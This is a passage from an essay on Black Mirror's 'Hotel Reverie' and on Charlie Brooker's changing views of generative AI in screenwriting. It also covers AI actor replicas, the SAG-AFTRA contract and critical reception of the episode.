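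The producers of *As Deep as the Grave* did get permission. They had cast Val Kilmer as a priest years before he died in 2025, but he was too ill to film, so they used generative AI to create a digital replica of him that plays the role. ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) reports that his estate approved the replica, received payment and contributed material. Sempere reported in August, in *As deep as the grave* (2026), that the replica is on screen for nearly an hour of the three-hour film and that its sources include archive images, voice recordings and family material. The film is due for release in 2027.

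When the film-makers showed a clip in December 2026, the director, Coerte Voorhees, compared it to the arrival of *Avatar* or *Star Wars*. The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) called the replica a "hollow mimic" and noted that it is notably younger than Kilmer was when he died. Kilmer had at least accepted the part. Dorothy had accepted hers too, but in 1949 she could not have imagined the film being made again with her still in it.

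Living American actors now have firmer protection under a four-year contract that members of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, ratified on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). About 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026).

The contract treats replicas and synthetic performers differently. A replica is made from the voice and likeness of a union performer, who must consent and be paid. A synthetic performer is an AI character not based on any particular actor, like Tilly Norwood, whose appearance in 2025 alarmed Hollywood. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must show that it brings "significant additional value" compared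 with both a human actor and a replica of one. The contract does not define the phrase, so its effect will depend on what the union can win in each negotiation.

Clara would count as a replica because she has Dorothy's face and voice. But the union bases its distinction on voice and likeness, and Dorothy's memories are what turn Clara into someone Brandy can love. A producer could get proper consent to use an actor's face without settling what else the system may learn about the actor.

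### Where the idea came from

Brooker first imagined a horror story in which somebody restoring an old silent vampire film discovers that they can talk to a person in it. Hurst's *Emma Corrin, Haolu Wang, and Charlie Brooker Discuss 'Black Mirror'* describes a preview at London's BFI Southbank where Brooker admitted that he had never got beyond "one sort of creepy moment".

He also had a comic idea about technology that replaces the lead in a James Bond film with the wrong man, someone "dweeby". He and Bisha K. Ali watched some Bond films to work on it. But the result looked too much like *Austin Powers*, he told Hatchett, and a Bond parody would have been expensive. Then, for the first time, he saw *Brief Encounter*, the 1945 British film about a love affair that comes to nothing. A vintage romance was simpler to stage and gave him a plot like that of *Back to the Future*, in which a visitor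 disrupts a story and has to put it right.

Both discarded ideas are still in the episode. Brandy at the piano is a version of the wrong person in the Bond role, and her phone call to Dorothy is a version of the conversation with old footage, with most of the horror removed.

Another influence was *Get Back*, Peter Jackson's documentary about the Beatles. In the NPR interview that Michigan Public published, Brooker said that Jackson's team had used technology to make the past "almost more vivid than it was at the time". He saw technology that lets people "re-enter versions of the past" as a new theme for the series. "Eulogy", in which a man uses a device to walk into old photographs, has the same theme, and Brooker guessed that a real version of the device was "probably five minutes away in some form". Brandy and the man in "Eulogy" both learn something about a woman that the surviving pictures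 didn't show.

### What its makers think of AI

Wang is the most openly hostile to AI in film-making. Chak, in *How was Black Mirror's Hotel Reverie made?*, quotes her hope that "people will realise AI is terrible for creativity" and her view that "AI cannot create love". In the same interview, she granted that the episode seems to show a more positive use of AI, and she told Directors UK much the same about the revival of old films. She describes the good in the story as coming from the two women, with the technology only bringing them together. That would make her two positions compatible, but the plot complicates her description because one of the women is herself an AI.

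Unlike ReDream, Wang spent three months preparing, including a week of rehearsals with Rae and Corrin. In one improvisation, Corrin played a blind prisoner, Rae tried to persuade them to leave the cage they had been born in, and Wang played the guard. Corrin also watched 1940s bloopers to see how the stars of the time behaved when they slipped out of character, which helped Corrin separate Dorothy from Clara.

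Corrin told TheWrap that they are "not a big fan" of AI, that it scares them, and that it would be terrible if it "started taking over the creative process and people's jobs". They saw the technology in "Hotel Reverie" mainly as a way of telling a love story, and were interested in the odd circumstances in which people can connect. Rae received the script just after the 2023 Hollywood strikes, in which AI was a central issue, and told TV Insider she was "completely against" the technology because it "would eliminate so many jobs".

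Brooker sounds milder than any of them. He told TheWrap that the episode shows a less "sinister" use of AI than the real world does, and he told NPR that he could see the value of AI as a tool that people operate and oversee. ReDream fits that description, since a roomful of people watches over the remake until one of them spills his coffee. But Brooker added that the danger comes when people get "written out of the equation". ReDream has done this to everyone in the cast except Brandy, so Rae's complaint about jobs applies even when the machine works perfectly.

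### Reception

Critics disagreed more about "Hotel Reverie" than about "Common People" or "Plaything". Den of Geek gave it five stars out of five, and IndieWire ranked it tenth of the series' 33 episodes, well above the other two. Wired ranked it last of the season's six episodes, and Collider also considered it the worst.

VODzilla.co gave "Hotel Reverie" scores of nine for its cast and crew, its philosophy and its romance, and called it almost a cousin of "San Junipero", the much-loved 2016 episode in which two women fall in love inside a simulation. Frame Rated also praised the love story and thought Corrin was the best thing in the episode, but found the technology "completely lacklustre" by comparison and the danger to Brandy unconvincing. Its critic also complained that the script mentions the difference between film as art and film as content but makes no point about it.

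That complaint is mostly fair. After coffee spills into the computer, the episode drops the question of whether anyone should remake films this way. The closest it comes to a verdict is having Streamberry's audience love the remake, which has a botched piano scene, a changed ending and a leading lady who is grieving for her co-star.

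## What Brooker has said about generative AI since 2023

Brooker has mostly held that AI writing is poor and that audiences want a human author however good it gets, but he has never committed himself to the claim that it will stay poor. The idea that he is dismissive of AI conflates these three claims. His mildness about ReDream may surprise anyone who remembers the 2023 headlines about him trying ChatGPT and finding it rubbish.

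### The ChatGPT test

In the July 2023 issue of the film magazine Empire, Brooker described trying ChatGPT, which had come out in November 2022. The first thing he typed was "generate Black Mirror episode". The result, he said, "at first glance, reads plausibly, but on second glance, is shit". He thought the software had looked up synopses of his old episodes and mushed them together, and he compared it to Mike Yarwood, a television impressionist of the 1970s.

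The comparison to an impressionist is more accurate, because a language model doesn't need to look up synopses to write an outline. It builds the text a small piece at a time from patterns it learned in training, so a bare request for a *Black Mirror* episode tends to produce a very typical one. By his own account, Brooker gave the software no character or premise. His verdict also concerns the ChatGPT of that time, which was about six months old when the interview appeared. OpenAI has replaced the models behind it several times since, so his test isn't evidence of what ChatGPT can write in 2026.

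Season 6 had finished shooting before ChatGPT was available, so Brooker's experiment with ChatGPT could not have encouraged him to break his own rules in that season. At most, it confirmed a decision he had already made. Empire nevertheless presented the experiment as a lesson in what not to do that had encouraged him to break those rules, and Taylor (2023), in *‘Black Mirror’ creator Charlie Brooker says he tried to get ChatGPT to*, repeated this for Fortune.

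On 16 June 2023 the magazine Dazed published Chen (2023), *Charlie Brooker on Black Mirror and the ‘powerful advantages’ of AI*, in which Brooker complained that other outlets had turned his remark into a story that he had used ChatGPT to write an episode. "That didn't happen!" he said, and added that ChatGPT could have done a lot of the rewrites. He did not object to the original interview or take back his verdict. He told Chen that the software's ideas were derivative and that it couldn't tell jokes. He had also asked it to describe an onion in the style of Philomena Cunk, the clueless television presenter he writes for.

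Another interview from the same month does not match the headlines well. Brooker told GQ that the output was too generic and dull to take seriously, then said, "It'll be undeniably perfect in five years". Pennington (2023), in *Charlie Brooker Speaks Out on Generative AI*, quotes this straight after the complaint about ChatGPT's story, so it reads as a forecast about scripts. In a longer version on the trade site NAB Amplify, Brooker has just been joking about images people were making with Midjourney, such as Paul McCartney eating an olive. "It" may therefore mean images, or generative AI as a whole. Either way, he expected fast improvement, and his five years end in 2028. He doubted that even perfect output would ever "replace the human experience".

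Brooker came closest to a flat prediction in The Irish Times' *Charlie Brooker on hitting the reset button in the new Black Mirror* (14 June 2023), where he said he did not think ChatGPT was "ever going to, touch wood, replace human writers". He also said he was crossing his fingers, which makes the remark closer to a hope than a forecast. He granted that ChatGPT was useful for cover letters and could imitate a neutral news report, but said it couldn't go out and report anything.

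### Writers hired to repair machine drafts

In 2023, Brooker feared for screenwriters even if generative AI never became good at writing. He described to Chen an executive who asks a machine for ten superheroes and gets ten bad ones, including Crab-Man, who got his powers from an angry radioactive crab. The machine can't write a usable Crab-Man script, so the executive brings in a writer "like a handyman for the day".

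The danger is partly about money. In a conversation that Pennington quotes, Brooker told the BBC's culture editor, Katie Razzall, that the person who makes such an idea usable would be paid less. The company would already own the character, and the writer would be brought in to fix the script, even though most of what made it worth filming would be the writer's work. In the season's production notes, Brooker also objected that ChatGPT takes in other people's writing "without paying them for the privilege".

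Brooker was not against writers using AI themselves. He compared it to Photoshop, which had given artists a powerful tool without replacing them, and told Chen that "writing tools should be in the hands of writers". His own example of an executive getting ten superheroes by typing a sentence weakens the comparison. Somebody has to operate Photoshop for hours, so it gave executives less reason to do without artists in the first stage of a job.

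### Fear, then boredom

In October 2023 Brooker told the ChatGPT story again, in a keynote at the first Sydney edition of the South by Southwest festival. DMARGE, an Australian lifestyle site, quoted the talk at length. This time he started with the "cold spike of fear, like animal terror" he felt as the first sentences appeared, because he thought the machine was replacing him. Then he read on and got bored, because the outline only imitated what he had already done. He likened the software to two children under one overcoat trying to get into a film for adults.

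Some of the coverage played down Brooker's fear. The A.V. Club's *Black Mirror creator doesn’t fear AI because it’s “boring,” “derivative”* quoted his remark about animal terror in its text but left it out of the headline. Its writer fairly objected that dull and derivative software might soon improve, and noted that Netflix had just advertised a well-paid job managing AI products.

Brooker had allowed that AI might improve in an interview that same week. Johnson, in *Talking Black Mirror and AI with Charlie Brooker at SXSW Sydney*, quotes him as saying that AI didn't generate original material "yet" and that he didn't expect it to replace writers particularly quickly, adding "he said naively". He had also found a use for it as a kind of conversational Google that could tell a writer what a Victorian chimney sweep might have eaten for breakfast. This use is risky because a made-up answer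 can sound as convincing as a true one, and he had told The Irish Times that ChatGPT was "not a fact-checker".

In the Sydney talk, Brooker also raised the worry that has changed least since. He said he was scared of "weaponised fake footage" at a time when people were already choosing their own version of the facts. He asked how people could solve their problems if they couldn't agree on what reality is.

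### "Joan Is Awful" and the interviews of 2024

"Joan Is Awful", which opened season 6 in June 2023, tied Brooker to the public argument about AI. Joan (Annie Murphy), a businesswoman, turns on the streaming service Streamberry one evening and finds a drama about the day she has just had, with Salma Hayek playing her. The service took the story from her personal data and made the programme with deepfake technology, which puts a real person's likeness into footage of things they never did.

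"Joan Is Awful" came out about a month into the Hollywood writers' strike and a month before the actors' strike. Brooker told the PA news agency that the episode had become "super timely" because of the discussion about "people's rights to their own image". In the same interview, carried in Echo Live's *Charlie Brooker says AI in Black Mirror could be used*, he said that the most frightening uses of the technology were "not quite what we explore".

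A year later he told The Hollywood Reporter that the episode began as a "terms and conditions gag". NAB Amplify quotes him as saying he meant to comment on the rights people sign away when they press "Accept", not on actors. Pennington suggests that Brooker's experiments with generative AI inspired the episode. ChatGPT can't have been the inspiration, because he wrote the script in the summer of 2022 and filmed it just before ChatGPT launched, though image generators were already available. He said Murphy and Hayek were worried about deepfakes before he was asked about them. According to The Express Tribune's *Black Mirror creator Charlie Brooker on the spooky timeliness* (2024), he had seen a photograph of a picket-line protester dressed as Joan.

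Brooker told Johnson he had wanted to make the episode quickly because in two years it might be competing with real deepfake shows. He told The Hollywood Reporter that "raw animal panic" takes over when a writer first sees what generative AI can produce. He also discussed "Joan Is Awful", its message about AI and the themes of the coming season in an interview with Deadline, according to Bleeding Cool's *Black Mirror Season 7 Episodes Are "Like OG Black Mirror"*.

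### 2025: better than him "soon"

By the spring of 2025, Brooker was less sure that he could write better than generative AI. On the British podcast The News Agents, he said that a writer who looks at ChatGPT immediately feels threatened, because it is "a 24 hour free version of me that you can just boss around". He did not think such tools were better than he was, and admitted that he would say that, but thought "they might be soon". Global Player's *Charlie Brooker on anxiety, AI and Black Mirror* (2025), which reports the conversation, calls AI his greatest concern. Those are the article's words, but Brooker did describe AI as a tsunami whose first waves were reaching the beach.

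His fears were mostly about generative AI's effect on truth. He expected people to become either more sceptical or more gullible, and thought young people would be better than older people at spotting fakes. He could not see how a society could solve a problem if it couldn't agree that the problem existed. He said much the same in April in Interview's *Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker on Drones, Rabbit Holes, and Broligarchy*. When the magazine asked for his immediate reaction to the word "reality", he said it was "under assault".

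In the same feature, Brooker answered a question about artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. He wondered whether this was the moment when "we're all, within an afternoon, obsolete", then said it might be better than what was happening now. He was joking in a quick-fire interview. He has said little else about AI escaping human control, and his worries are nearly always about what people will do with the software.

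Brooker took the same position on NPR on 10 April, calling technology "a neutral tool" in an interview that Michigan Public published. He thought almost anyone with a job could look at ChatGPT and worry about being replaced, and he did not want people cut out "emotionally, physically, financially". When A Martínez asked whether *Black Mirror* should change the way governments regulate AI, Brooker said he was "not trying to sort of influence policy". He described the show as "more me worrying", in a way he hoped was entertaining.

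The idea that AI is a neutral tool fits Brooker's fears about jobs, since an executive decides whether to use it to help a writer or to pay a writer less. It fits his fears about truth less well, because once anybody can make convincing footage cheaply, viewers have reason to doubt real footage too, even if most people who own the tool never misuse it.

In other interviews that season, Brooker was more hopeful about art. He told the Associated Press that AI, like the tools in Photoshop, was useful "if a human is ultimately operating them". Without a creative human, he said, there was only a product, "synthetic material, which I just don't think would fly". SlashFilm's *How Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker Really Feels About AI* quotes the interview, including his joke that something with metal fingers might replace him tomorrow. He told Awards Focus that people would "always want human-generated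 art" and that AI could do a great deal of good in medicine. He mentioned that the printing press had put monks who copied Bibles out of work, but said, without explaining why, that AI "feels different".

### When the script becomes a prompt

In August 2025, Brooker told an audience of British television executives at the Edinburgh TV Festival about a prediction from another writer, whom he did not name and called "much cleverer" than himself. The writer predicted that screenwriters would keep their jobs, but "we'll be getting notes based on AI-generated animatics of our scripts". An animatic is a rough moving preview of a script, made before filming. An executive would use AI to make one from the script, watch it and send the writer comments.

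DeArmitt's *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker isn't worried about AI taking writers' jobs* gives the fullest quotation. Brooker imagined the comments: "Maybe lose the bit with the pig. Why does everyone have eight fingers?" The idea worried him, and he found it plausible because "the script becomes a prompt". Geo.tv's *'Black Mirror' creator Charlie Brooker afraid scripts could become AI prompts* (2025) reports that the other writer had advised him to feed his scripts to AI, but in DeArmitt's quotation the writer was predicting what executives would do.

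This reverses the order of work in the Crab-Man story. In 2023 Brooker feared that a machine would write first and a person would repair the draft, whereas now a person writes the script and a machine previews it for the people who decide whether to film it. The software can do damage even if it writes badly, as long as an executive trusts the preview. The fingers in Brooker's joke are a fault in the preview, not the script, and an executive who finds the third act boring may also be blaming the script for a fault in the preview, though less obviously. The pig is presumably a reference to the first episode of *Black Mirror*, about a prime minister and a pig, which could not have been made if the note had been followed.

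Brooker has less to fear from this than most writers. He told Interview that Netflix had never really given him a dumb note, which he found almost annoying. In Edinburgh he also wondered whether executives would want to hand over this part of a job they enjoyed. He ended by hoping there would still be "a job for keeping keyboards warm with flesh".

He seems to have tried ChatGPT again by then, for help with a computer game. Particle's *Charlie Brooker Warns AI Could Turn Scripts Into Automated Animatic Notes*, a brief summary by a news aggregator, reports that the chatbot gave him wrong instructions and wasted his time. It also reports that in the same talk he imagined cinemas that scan the audience's faces and put them into the film, including recast versions of classics, which would combine "Joan Is Awful" with "Hotel Reverie".

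### 2026: *Blackmere* and season 8

Brooker appears to have said nothing of substance about generative AI in 2026. In January he told Glassman that *Black Mirror* would return "just in time for reality to catch up with it", and that he had started thinking about the new season. Filming was under way by August. He did not say what the stories would be about.

His other Netflix series, *Blackmere*, stars Paddy Considine as a tormented detective hunting a serial killer. Netflix calls it "an absurd comedy disguised as an incredibly serious crime thriller" (The A.V. Club, *Charlie Brooker goes from Black Mirror to Blackmere in first look*, 2026). It is due in early 2027 (Casey, *First look images of Charlie Brooker's Blackmere released*, 2026), and its publicity so far has been about the cast and the jokes.

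### Is he dismissive?

Brooker's answers to the three claims have moved at different speeds:

| | Is AI writing poor? | Will it stay poor? | Do audiences want a human author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Yes, it is derivative and can't tell jokes | No, if "perfect in five years" covers writing | Probably |
| October 2023 | Yes, it is boring | He leaves it open: not original "yet" | Probably, since he can't see it replacing "messy people" |
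| Spring 2025 | It is not better than he is | No, it "might be soon" | Yes, always |
| August 2025 | He doesn't say | He doesn't say | Yes, there will be demand for human stories |

Brooker was dismissive of ChatGPT's outline in 2023, but not of AI in general. He was frightened at first and then bored, and he expected the technology to improve even while he was insulting it.

On the first claim, at least one powerful person in British television now seems to disagree with Brooker's old verdict. The BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, said AI-generated episodes of *Doctor Who* had impressed him, and the screenwriter Russell T Davies called the comments "clumsy", according to C21Media's *Russell T Davies rebukes BBC chief Matt Brittin for ‘clumsy’ comments* (2026). One executive's reaction is weak evidence about quality. In a proper test, judges would assess a mix of human and machine scripts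 without knowing which was which. But Brittin's reaction is directly relevant to Brooker's fears about jobs, because executives decide what gets made before audiences can express a preference.

A blind comparison would not refute the third claim, even if the machine clearly won, because it hides what Brooker thinks people care about. A better test would be to show everyone the same script and tell only half of them that a machine wrote it. In remarks that Pennington quotes, Brooker argued for the claim using the example of the Beatles. He thought more of their music made with AI would be welcome, but that people would be interested because of the four men and their history.

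That is persuasive about a band as famous as the Beatles, but less so about an ordinary television drama whose writer most viewers could not name. A preference for human authors can protect writers only if viewers know whether a person wrote what they are watching, and Brooker expects that to become harder and harder to tell.
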